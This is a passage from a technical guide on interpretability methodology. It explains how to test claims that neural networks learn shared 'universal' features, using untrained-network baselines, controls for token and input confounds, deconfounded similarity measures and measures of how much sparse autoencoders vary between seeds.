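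Their TinyStories result is harder to interpret. The paper gives 9,930 pairs next to the unfiltered score for one direction of matching, and 13,073 pairs next to the filtered score for the other, so a reader cannot tell how many pairs the filter removed in either direction.

A complete account gives the count at each step for the real data and for the null, and separates latents that the researcher excluded from latents that failed. This example is invented:

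| Step | Real data | Mismatched text |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in network A's dictionary | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Excluded before matching (punctuation, too few firings) | 6,384 | 6,384 |
| Candidates | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Best match has a correlation of at least 0.5 | 4,500 | 300 |
| The pair also shares a top token | 3,600 | 60 |
| The pair is also one-to-one | 3,000 | 50 |

The researcher can then write: "Of 16,384 latents, 10,000 were candidates, and 3,000 of those (30%) had a partner that met every criterion. The same procedure on mismatched text found 50 (0.5%)." The 3,000 matches are 18% of the whole dictionary. Judging by the null, about 50 of them, or 1.7%, arose by chance. If she also scores the geometry, she should report the score for all 10,000 best matches beside the score for the 3,000. If she tried several correlation thresholds and reported the one with the largest gap, she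 should also choose the best threshold separately for each shuffle in the null.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports its main result in nearly this form. It tests, in SAEs on vision models, whether the effect of removing a latent carries over to the matching latent in an SAE trained from another seed. Of 512 matched pairs, 54, 230 and 356 passed in the three settings. When the researchers gave each latent another latent's match, none of 4,608 pairs passed, which suggests a false-pass rate below about 0.1% for random matches. They add that this control changes only the matching, so it cannot isolate any effect of what the decoders learned.

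## Compare with untrained networks

Universality claims are usually about what networks learn, but two networks may respond alike to the same inputs before either has learned anything. Shuffled partners and mismatched text show how much agreement a matching procedure produces by accident, but not whether the rest comes from training, because both nulls use trained networks. A universality claim therefore also needs a comparison with the score that the whole procedure gives to untrained networks, which have the same architecture but random weights.

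### Why a random network already has structure

Although its weights are random, an untrained network is a fixed function of its input, so the same text always gives the same activations, and similar inputs tend to give similar ones. In a transformer, each token enters as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table. Every layer then adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The embedding remains part of that total, so even a late layer of a random transformer carries information about the current token.

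Random layers can also preserve superposition, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of many features, nearly all of them zero, and each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

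Wx = (WD)z.

Multiplying x by W changes only the directions of the features, not their strengths, so an SAE that could find the features in x has a good chance of finding them in Wx.

Real layers also apply a non-linear function, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks on artificial data. SAEs could describe the outputs with few active latents, and it mattered little whether the inputs contained sparse features or were Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. A random network may therefore create some of the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find, as well as preserve structure already in its inputs. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

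Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of its input a random layer in an image classifier passes on. They studied 13 trained networks, nine of them trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they fitted a linear map from the layer's output back to the small patches of input that its filters read. Then they gave the layer random weights and repeated the test. The score is the share of the variation in the patches that the map recovers.

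Averaged over layers, the trained weights scored between 0.10 lower and 0.04 higher than the random ones, and lower in 10 of the 13 networks. So a random layer usually passes on about as much of its input as a trained one, or slightly more. Whether a layer had enough output channels for the variety in its input predicted its score better than whether it was trained, and layers with enough channels passed on nearly everything. However, each test randomised only one layer and fed it activations from the trained layers below, so the results do not show how much of the input would survive a fully random network.

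### Sparse autoencoders on randomised language models

Heap and colleagues wanted to know whether the usual ways of judging an SAE can tell a trained language model from a random one. They used the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model in which Gaussian noise replaces every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it replaces;
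- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings and the matching table that turns its final activations back into tokens;
- the "step-0" model, which has the weights that Pythia started with before any training;
- a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appears, so the model cannot tell which token it is reading.

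The SAEs had 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream and kept only the 32 strongest latents for each token. The team trained them on 100 million tokens of web text. Results were similar in some repeats with a billion tokens, and when the team varied the dictionary size and sparsity level on the 160-million-parameter model.

The main metric was an automated interpretability score. For each of 100 random latents per SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of what the latent responds to, based on examples of text on which the latent fired. The same model then judged, from the explanation alone, whether marked tokens in a set of passages were ones on which the latent fires. The score is the AUROC of these judgments, so 0.5 is chance.

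In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomised versions' activations with an accuracy closer to that for the trained model than to that for the noise control. The comparison could not include one standard measure, which is how much worse a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A random model already predicts so badly that the replacement makes no meaningful difference.

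Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control in 2023, but their interpretability scores did separate a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, in which randomised versions of the smallest models scored fairly low and the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as the models grew.

Dictionary size may explain part of this trend. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as dictionaries grow, which makes them easier to explain. In their set-up, the 70-million-parameter model has a dictionary of 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary. The largest model has a dictionary of about 262,000, enough for several latents per token.

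The result may also depend on the data. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues think the results differ because language is already sparse in a way that matches meaning. A rare word such as "serendipitous" directly indicates a concept, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare on the board.

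Heap and colleagues found that in a large enough model, latents can be just as easy to interpret when the network has learned nothing. This weakens an argument often made alongside universality tests, that matched latents must be learned features because they are easy to interpret. Heap and colleagues did not match latents between networks, so their study gives no false-match rate for such a test.

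### What the latents of a random network respond to

The obvious reply is that the two kinds of SAE find different things, and the interpretability score does not measure the difference. The explanation "fires on the word *Tuesday*" is easy to write and check. An explanation for a latent that fires on sarcasm is harder to write and check, but that latent reveals much more about what the network has learned.

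Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each latent spreads its activation over different tokens. They took the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and calculated the share p of its total activation that falls on each token in the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth, so most latents there fire on one or a few tokens.

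This supports the reply, and the researchers accept it. They do not claim that SAEs find no more in trained models than in random ones. But low entropy is an imperfect sign of a simple latent. A latent that fires on "court" only in legal texts has an entropy of 0 bits, even though it depends on context. High entropy alone does not show abstraction either. The noise control had consistently high entropy because its latents had no stable tokens to respond to. Entropy is more useful alongside the interpretability score, which was near chance for the noise control. A latent that fires on many different tokens and has an accurate explanation is a much better candidate for a learned feature.

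Single-token latents are a problem for universality claims because they match so easily. Two latents that fire only on "Tuesday" will correlate almost perfectly, like the units for "pone", even if they come from unrelated random transformers. Comparing the models on mismatched text would not reveal the problem, because the match disappears when they read different documents. Only a comparison of untrained networks would show that the match did not need training.

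If two untrained models drew their embeddings at random, the decoder vectors of their single-token detectors have no reason to be arranged alike, so the directions for "Tuesday", "Wednesday" and "carburettor" could be arranged differently in each model. An untrained null can therefore be hard to beat on a match rate based on activations and easy to beat on a score based on geometry. The results between trained models are consistent with this. Lan and colleagues found their highest geometry scores in the middle layers, and the first layers never scored significantly above shuffled pairs. If single-token detectors had produced the scores, high scores would have been most likely in the first layers, which are closest to the embeddings.

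### The floor for 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, scored universality on a much larger scale and included untrained baselines. Their set has 162 image models with many architectures, training objectives and datasets, one of them untrained. They built the score in five steps:

1. Run 22,248 photographs of objects through a model and record the activations of its second-to-last layer. Calculate how similar the activations are for every pair of photographs.
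2. Summarise that table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a number that is zero or positive. One dimension might have high numbers for animals and another for red objects.
3. Compare the dimensions with those of a second model, using the square of the cosine between the two lists of numbers, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total.
4. Shuffle the photographs of one model 1,000 times and repeat the pairing each time. Calibrate each dimension's real score against the 95th percentile of its shuffled scores, with the formula that Gröger and colleagues used.
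5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other 160 models and average the results.

Step 4 is necessary because two lists without negative numbers always have some positive similarity, even if they are unrelated.

Universality scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with a median of 0.22. The highest scores are well below 1, partly because the method does not give identical dimensions when run twice on the same model. Two such runs typically scored 0.84 against each other, so the top score is 64% of the score expected for a perfect match. Random noise, raw image pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of the scale.

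That is good evidence that training produces most of the agreement, since the untrained networks were given the same photographs and went through the same pipeline. Some trained networks also scored low. The set includes 25 networks with the same architecture and training dataset, each trained for a different visual task. When Mahner and colleagues grouped these by type of task, the groups averaged only 0.05 to 0.12, with removing noise from images the lowest and recognising objects the highest. So a low score does not show that a network is untrained. It can also mean that the network learned something the other networks' tasks did not require.

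The content of the dimensions supports the same conclusion. The team asked people to look at the photographs that score highest on a dimension and say what they have in common. People could make no sense of 78% of the least universal dimensions, but only 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs at least partly by the kind of object or concept shown. A network with random weights would have trouble grouping photographs by kind of object when the objects differ in colour, shape and angle. Agreement about colour or texture would be less persuasive, because raw pixels contain that information.

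### Two comparisons with different answers

On this measure, both universality and any untrained baseline depend on which models are in the set, so a researcher has to decide what to compare the untrained network with.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether a match needs training on both sides. If a researcher has found a curve detector in network A and a similar unit in network B, she should also look for the best match in an untrained copy of B. If that match is just as good, B did not need to learn anything to pass the test. Lan and colleagues included a control like this, comparing SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on a randomised copy of it. The control tests whether their pairing, filters and geometry scores would show similarity when only one of the models has learned anything.

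She can also compare two untrained networks with each other. This measures how much agreement comes from the architecture, the inputs and the SAE alone. It is the natural null for a claim that networks *converge*, because that claim implies training made them more alike than they were at the start.

The two nulls can give very different results. Two untrained vision networks might agree closely because both group pictures by overall brightness. Two trained ones might agree closely because both group them by object, and a trained network might have almost nothing in common with an untrained one. Anyone who ran only the comparison between untrained networks would conclude that training added nothing, and anyone who ran only the mixed comparison would not find out that untrained networks agree at all. These invented scores show how to read the three figures together:

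| Trained with trained | Trained with untrained | Untrained with untrained | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Training produced the agreement |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Both kinds agree among themselves, but about different things |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Architecture and inputs are enough to produce the agreement |

In the second row, training has replaced one shared structure with another. The networks share learned features, but the researcher cannot say that training made them more similar. If she had reported only the difference between the first and last columns, she would have missed the learned features.

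### How to build the untrained network

Different methods of randomising a network preserve different properties of the trained one. A null baseline that preserves more of them is harder to beat, and a score that beats it supports a narrower conclusion.

| Null network | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Starting weights from before training | Architecture and the developer's method of initialisation |
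| Gaussian weights matched to each trained matrix | Also the mean and spread of the trained weights |
| Trained weights, shuffled within each matrix | Also the exact set of values, including extreme ones |
| Random directions with the trained spectrum | How unevenly each matrix stretches its input |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | What the embeddings learned |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then |

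A model with its starting weights is the most literal untrained network, and developers have published these weights for some models, including Pythia. This baseline may be too weak, because the scale of the weights often changes during training and affects how strongly each layer writes to the residual stream. Heap and colleagues found that models with matched Gaussian weights resembled the trained models more closely than models with the starting weights did, especially among the larger models. A researcher who used only the starting weights could credit training with a similarity that comes from the scale of the weights.

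An untrained network should also come from a different seed than the network it is compared with. If two models began from identical weights, their untrained versions are the same network and will match perfectly, which reveals nothing about the effects of architecture or inputs. Comparing a trained model with its own starting weights has a similar problem. Neurons tend to keep their positions through training, so a trained network can resemble its starting weights for reasons unrelated to shared features. Zhu and colleagues' test of descent relies on this tendency.

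Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix preserves the matrix's overall size, measured by the sum of the squared weights, but scatters any concentration of large weights in particular rows or columns. How a matrix stretches its input depends on those concentrations, so a shuffled matrix will usually stretch its input more evenly than the original.

To preserve that property, a researcher can use the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as

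W = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V are directions in the input, the columns of U are directions in the output, and the entries of Σ, called singular values, measure how strongly the matrix maps each input direction to its output direction. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced U and V with random directions and kept the trained Σ. They also tried the reverse, with trained directions and random singular values. Two other controls copied how often each channel fires and the settings of the normalisation layer, respectively.

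In all 13 networks, copying the trained singular values or firing rates reduced how much of the input random weights passed on. Copying the trained directions increased it in 11. In ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, the trained and random weights differed by only 0.003 on average, but the three controls changed the score by +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022. Effects in opposite directions can cancel, so a trained network that scores the same as a random one may still have changed a great deal. No single property explained the gap in every network, so a null that matches only one property is unlikely to be the strictest for all architectures.

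Copying the trained directions is a useful experiment but a poor null for universality, because the directions are a large part of what the network learned. A null that contains them may reproduce the features the claim is about.

Keeping the trained embeddings has the same drawback to a lesser degree, because embeddings can hold a lot of learned information. Zhong and Andreas found that randomly initialised transformers can acquire algorithmic abilities when training changes only their embeddings. A null with trained embeddings suits a claim about later layers, for example that two models build the same features by combining words. For a claim about everything the models have learned, the researcher should randomise the embeddings too.

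A language model may learn simple patterns quickly, so an early checkpoint is not equivalent to an untrained network. A researcher can plot the match rate between two models over a series of checkpoints, starting from the untrained weights, to see when it rises above the floor. If the rate is already at its final level after 1% of training, whatever the models share appeared early.

Whatever the null, a researcher should train new SAEs on the random network with the same text, dictionary size and sparsity as for the trained one. The trained network's SAE was not trained on vectors like the random network's activations, so reusing it would make the null far too easy to beat. The filters, the search over layers and the denominator must also be the same as for the real data. The noise control in Heap and colleagues' study has a related weakness as a baseline for universality. It shows that the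 interpretability score can fall to chance, but it removes the identity of the tokens, which every real network receives. Later sections cover variation between SAEs trained on the same network, including the effect of random directions inside the SAE.

The comparison needs several random networks, because a single one could be unusual. Random networks need no training, although their SAEs do. As with trained networks, the researcher should calculate the uncertainty in the floor by resampling networks rather than pairs.

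### Reading a trained score against the floor

The simplest way to use the floor is to subtract it. If 30% of latents match between trained networks and 12% between untrained ones, training accounts for 18 percentage points only if the 12% survived training unchanged. Training may turn some single-token latents into more complex ones, and it may also produce new latents that respond to single tokens.

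It helps to divide the latents by type before comparing the rates. In this invented example, each pair of networks has 10,000 candidate latents, divided by the entropy measure into those that fire mostly on one token and the rest:

| Type of latent | Matched, trained pair | Matched, untrained pair |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly one token | 2,400 of 4,000 (60%) | 5,400 of 9,000 (60%) |
| Several tokens | 600 of 6,000 (10%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
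| All | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) | 5,420 of 10,000 (54%) |

The trained networks match less well overall than the untrained ones because they have fewer single-token latents, which match at the same rate in both. This doesn't rule out universality, because among the other latents the trained networks match five times as often. The evidence for shared learned features is the 600 matched pairs among those other latents, about 120 of which (2% of 6,000) would be expected at the untrained rate.

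The baseline from untrained networks can also vary with depth. Heap and colleagues found that latents became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models but not in those of random models. A baseline from an early layer may therefore be wrong for a late one, so researchers should calculate it for each pair of layers they report.

Matches can be real even when their score only equals the floor. Both networks may have a latent for "Tuesday". Someone who wants to monitor mentions of Tuesday can use it in either network, but she can't claim that the networks acquired it by learning.

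## Separate what the inputs impose from what the networks learn

Dividing latents by entropy picks out the ones that fire on a single token, but other simple properties of the text can also produce matches. Two units may both fire at the start of a document, or after every comma. This is trivial convergence, in which two units match because both follow something directly visible in the input. Such a match is not evidence that the networks learned the same computation.

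### How far a feature is from the input

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons they found in GPT-2 by what makes them fire. After looking through many by hand, they wrote several hundred automatic tests based on labels such as "this token contains a digit". Each test measures how much of a neuron's variance the label explains:

1 − [(1 − β)·σ₀² + β·σ₁²] / σ²

Here β is the fraction of tokens with the label, σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the neuron's activation on tokens with and without the label, and σ² is the variance over all tokens. A score of 1 means the neuron's activation depends only on the label. The most common type of neuron fired on one particular word or part of a word.

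| What the unit follows | Example | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| The current token | One word, or tokens for one letter of the alphabet | First two layers |
| Position in the text | Activity that depends on how many tokens came before | First three layers |
| The previous token | Fires after a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Grammar or topic | Plurals, medical text, places in Japan | Grammar: all depths |
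| The next token | Raises the probability of years from 1700 to 2050 | Second half |

Matches in the first three rows are weak evidence of shared learning, because a short rule can reproduce the units' behavior. A match on grammar or topic is usually stronger evidence, though some topic neurons may only be detecting the source of the text, such as a collection of medical abstracts.

The last row has a related problem. Two language models learn to predict the same text, so their late units can match because, for example, a year comes next at the same places for both. Neurons that lower the probability of certain tokens fired far more often when one of those tokens came next. The text can therefore impose matches in both early and late layers.

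Vision features range from brightness and colour, through edges and textures, to object parts, kinds of object and finally the labels the network has to produce. When Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis a tenth of the way through each model, people judged only 3% of the dimensions to be purely about a kind of object or concept. Average universality was 0.38 at that depth, compared with 0.20 in the second-to-last layer. Mahner and colleagues scored each depth against the same depth in other models, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but shared images would produce this kind of high agreement near the input.

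### Remove the token and match what is left

The most direct control is to predict each unit's activation from the token and its position, then match only the part that the prediction misses:

1. Split the documents into two halves.
2. On the first half, fit a regression that predicts the unit's activation from the current token and its position. For the token alone, the prediction is the unit's average activation on that token.
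3. On the second half, subtract the prediction from the actual activation. The remainder is the residual.
4. Do the same for every unit in the other network, and search for best matches among the residuals.
5. Repeat the search on mismatched text to find the new chance level.

Without the split, a token that occurs only once would have an average equal to its single activation, so its residual would be zero whatever the unit computes. Tokens missing from the first half have no average, so the researcher should leave them out and report how many there were.

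In this invented example, two units process the same 1,000 tokens, and "Tuesday" appears four times. Both units are inactive on the other 996 tokens. To keep the arithmetic short, the averages use those same four occurrences.

| "Tuesday" | Unit A | Unit B | A minus its average | B minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | −3 | −3 |
| Second | 6 | 12 | −3 | +3 |
| Third | 12 | 6 | +3 | −3 |
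| Fourth | 12 | 12 | +3 | +3 |

The correlation between A and B over the 1,000 tokens is 0.90. But the products of the residuals are 9, −9, −9 and 9, which add up to zero, so the residuals are uncorrelated. Both units detect "Tuesday", but how strongly one fires on a particular Tuesday doesn't predict how strongly the other does.

The general relation is

r = √(R_A·R_B)·r_token + √((1 − R_A)(1 − R_B))·r_rest,

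where R_A and R_B are the shares of each unit's variance that the token explains, r_token is the correlation between the predicted parts and r_rest is the correlation between the residuals. In the example, R_A and R_B are 0.9, r_token is 1 and r_rest is 0, which gives 0.9. If the residuals had matched perfectly, r would have been 1.0, and if they had been exact opposites it would have been 0.8. So even a correlation of 0.8 or more can leave open whether the units treat context in the same way.

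Real matches on context remain after the control subtracts each unit's average activation on a word. Suppose two units, one in each network, activate at 10 on "court" in two legal passages and at 0 on "court" in two passages about tennis. Each unit averages 5 on that word, so its residuals are +5, +5, −5 and −5, and the correlation between the two units' residuals is 1.

Some units will have almost no residual, and a correlation between such small residuals is meaningless. The researcher can require that, say, at least 10% of a unit's variance remains after the regression. She should report the units below this threshold as token or position detectors and keep them in the denominator.

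The regression can also remove too little or too much. A unit that fires on "York" only after "New" keeps a large residual, although a two-word rule explains it. Adding the previous token to the regression would fix this, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so the regression can include only common ones. Late layers may also need the next token as a predictor. The regression removes too much when a word is closely tied to a context. For example, "plaintiff" appears almost only in legal text, so the regression will attribute to that word some of the activity of a unit that detects legal context. A match between networks may therefore disappear even when they share the feature.

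### Use inputs on which the surface cues are balanced

The researcher can instead design the inputs so that simple cues cannot explain the match. Olsson and colleagues' repeated random tokens are an example. To test whether a unit responds to law or to the word "court", she could write equal numbers of four kinds of passage, with similar lengths and with the key word at the same position. These average activations are invented:

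| | Legal passage | Tennis passage |
|---|---|---|
| With "court" | 10 | 9 |
| Without "court" | 1 | 0 |

The word "court" raises the unit's activation by 9 on average and the legal topic raises it by 1, so the unit is a detector for the word. If its match in another network shows the same pattern, the two units have little in common beyond responding to that word.

This works only for cues the researcher has thought of, and writing the passages takes time. It is better suited to checking a few important matches than to screening a whole dictionary.

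Photographs are harder to balance. Mahner and colleagues used a set with 12 pictures of each kind of object, which differ in things like colour and viewpoint. In the most universal tenth of their dimensions, about 78% of the variance was between kinds of object. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was between pictures of the same kind. This agrees with the labels people gave the dimensions, but an object's kind and its appearance can be correlated. Most bananas are yellow, for instance, so a dimension for yellow things would also separate bananas from other objects.

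### Compare with a baseline that learns nothing

For language models, a researcher can build a list of artificial units, each of which outputs 1 when a certain token, short phrase or position occurs and 0 otherwise. She then finds the best match for each unit in network A, both on this list and in network B. If the match on the list is at least as good, the match in B is no evidence that the networks learned anything in common beyond the rule the artificial unit follows. In the "Tuesday" example, unit A has a correlation of 0.95 with an artificial unit that marks every "Tuesday", but only 0.90 with unit B.

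For images, the equivalent baseline is the principal components of the raw pixels, which Mahner and colleagues used. The first 50 components averaged 0.031, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.196 for trained networks. The strongest patterns in the pixels therefore cannot account for the agreement between trained networks.

They also tested whether less obvious image properties could explain it. They predicted each dimension from 18 image statistics, including brightness, contrast, edges and colour, and separately from a language model's representation of each object's name. Dimensions that the names predicted well tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.62. For the image statistics, the correlation was about zero. The comparison is not quite even, because they used the names to predict each dimension's average over an object's 12 pictures, and the image statistics to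 predict its value for individual pictures.

### Change the tokenizer or the language

Two models with the same tokenizer receive text cut into identical pieces, so they can share units for fragments that have no meaning of their own. Models with different tokenizers avoid this, but their activations no longer line up token by token. The researcher can align them by text span:

1. Run the same raw text through both models and record which characters each token covers.
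2. Choose spans that both models can represent, such as whole words.
3. For each unit, take its highest activation on any token in the span.
4. Correlate the units over spans instead of tokens.

Both models still read the same words, so she should also subtract each unit's average for each word before matching.

Comparing models of different languages would also remove most of the shared words. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose such a test using Goldfish, a collection of small language models for 350 languages. The models have the same architecture and training budget, but each learned from text in only one language. Zhou and Salhan plan to train SAEs on every layer of each model and run translations of the same sentences through the models. For each pair of languages, the Hungarian algorithm would pair the latents one to one by how their activations correlate across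 sentences. The alignment score would be the average correlation of the pairs.

The three-page paper describes the method but reports no results and does not specify which languages the comparison will include, so it is not yet evidence for or against universality.

Only one of its three baselines is a real null. Shuffling the order of the latents before matching changes nothing, because the algorithm finds the best pairing regardless of their order. Matching a model with a reordered copy of itself gives a perfect score, which is a ceiling. The real null shuffles the sentences in one language, so that each is paired with an unrelated sentence in the other language.

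Even a score above that baseline could be trivial. Zhou and Salhan expect the shared features to include punctuation, numerals and structural delimiters, which often survive translation unchanged. A Finnish sentence containing "1997" will probably still contain it when translated into Swahili. Before matching, researchers could regress each latent on the sentence's length and its counts of digits, punctuation marks and names. If latents for a concept such as disease still matched across the two languages, that would be much stronger evidence of shared features, since the words for it look different.

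### Subtract the similarity of the inputs

Whole-space measures such as CKA and RSA compare tables of similarities between inputs instead of single units, so they need a different correction. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the early layers of any network, which makes the tables of unrelated networks resemble each other.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove the part of each table that the inputs explain. If K is a network's table and K₀ is the same kind of table calculated from the raw inputs, the corrected table is

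K′ = K − a·K₀, where a = Σ(K₀·K) / Σ(K₀²).

The sums run over all entries, and this value of a makes what remains of K as small as possible. The researcher corrects both networks' tables and then compares them as usual. The subtraction can leave a table with negative eigenvalues, which CKA does not allow, so Cui and colleagues set these to zero and rescale the rest before computing CKA.

This invented example has three pictures, the first two of which have similar pixels:

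| Pictures | Pixels | Network A | Network B | A corrected | B corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Before the correction, the similarities in A and B have a correlation of 0.97, nearly all of it due to pictures 1 and 2. Afterwards, the correlation is about −0.2, because A places picture 3 closer to picture 1 than expected from the pixels, and B places it closer to picture 2.

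Cui and colleagues first demonstrated the problem on the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 20 pictures. Two networks with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned copy. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. With so few pictures, some of the 0.99 may come from CKA's small-sample bias rather than from similar pixels.

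A larger test paired an ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how many pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA scored 0% of the pairs significantly higher when the random networks had noisy weights and 28% when they had shuffled weights. Corrected CKA scored 100% significantly higher in both cases. From the fifth block on, the share was at most 4% with either version.

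Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes. They also acknowledge that simple subtraction may not remove the input's effect in deep layers. Subtracting the previous layer's table instead helped there, but it discards whatever the earlier layers had in common.

The benefit of the correction depended on the task. In one test, a language model was fine-tuned separately on four languages to check whether it changed more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between a language's similarity to English and the fine-tuned model's similarity to the original was −0.36 with CKA and 0.92 with the correction. In another test, similarity between networks was used to predict similarity in their accuracy on distorted images, and the correction only raised the correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

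Later results support the premise that inputs alone can make networks agree. In Mahner and colleagues' study, untrained versions of 79 architectures scored 0.223 against one another, about as high as the 0.196 that trained models scored against one another. The untrained versions scored only 0.047 against the trained models.

Raw pixels scored about as low as noise when compared with the trained models, so pixel similarities may miss much of what an architecture extracts from an image without training. A stricter correction could calculate K₀ from an untrained network's activations. For text, K₀ could be the share of tokens that two passages have in common.

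### Does it matter if the data force the match?

A defender of universality could object that these controls remove what the hypothesis predicts. On this view, networks that learn from the same world should converge because the world has structure, so a match due to the data supports the hypothesis. Mahner and colleagues similarly suggest that universal dimensions reflect aspects of the visual world itself, and that biological vision should therefore share them.

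Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (a correlation of 0.74) and people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Further training to agree with human judgments made eight of nine models more universal. Among untrained networks, universality was almost unrelated to how well they predicted brain activity (0.06), but it still had a correlation of 0.67 with how well they predicted human judgments. Some of the agreement with people may therefore come from the pictures and the architecture.

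The objection is right about structure that a network has to learn to extract. Photographs of dogs differ so much in their pixels that a network needs many layers of computation to group them. If two networks both learn to do so, the data forced them to converge, but they still had to learn the grouping. A network doesn't have to learn a token's identity in this way, because it receives the identity as input. The test is whether a baseline that learns nothing can reproduce the match.

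Token detectors can also be evidence of shared learning, because two networks might agree on which tokens get a neuron. A language model already has an embedding for every token, so it did not have to use neurons for this. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons act as an extended embedding with more capacity. If each network has neurons for 200 of 50,000 tokens, chance alone would give an average overlap of 200 × 200 / 50,000, or 0.8 tokens. An overlap of 60 would be far above that, but common words are more likely to get a neuron in any network, so the null should draw tokens in proportion to their frequency.

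For networks given similar data, the objection supports the claims that some features recur and that a given share of them do, but not the claim that the networks compute a feature in the same way. Two quite different mechanisms can be active on the same tokens.

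## Measure how much the sparse autoencoder itself varies

When the units are SAE latents, a match rate depends on the two SAEs as well as on the two networks. Two SAEs trained on the same network learn partly different latents, and this variation makes networks look less alike than they are. If both SAEs start from the same random weights, they may stay similar whatever they learn from, which inflates the match rate.

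To allow for differences between runs, a researcher can measure the seed ceiling, the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same network with different random seeds. Suppose network B is an exact copy of network A. Training an SAE on B with a new seed is then the same as training a second SAE on A, so the match rate between the two networks will be the seed ceiling, not 100%. Networks that are only similar would not be expected to match at a higher rate. A match rate of 30% would be poor if the ceiling were 90%, but close to the highest expected if it were 32%.

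### Why two SAEs on one network disagree

An SAE starts with random vectors, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve the reconstruction. Many different dictionaries reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the starting vectors influence which one the SAE learns. Suppose a network's activations on legal citations vary by country and by type of court, and an SAE has only two latents to represent them. With one set of starting vectors, it may learn a latent for each of two countries, and with another, a latent for each of two types of court. Both dictionaries are valid, but all four latents may lack a good match in the other SAE.

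Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation to the SAE's training objective, which has many local optima. They suspect the popular TopK design makes the variation worse. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so a small change in a latent's strength can switch it off.

Some features may also be too rare for an SAE to learn. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, with some directions far more common than others. Then they trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of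 them among the most common. The remaining latents helped reconstruct the activations without pointing along a true feature, so there is little reason to expect two runs to learn the same ones.

### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on a middle layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, 30% were shared.

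They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent were equally likely to reappear, a 42% match rate would leave only about 1% (0.58⁸) without a counterpart. So the latents must differ greatly in how reproducible they are.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and took one as the anchor. For each latent in the anchor, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

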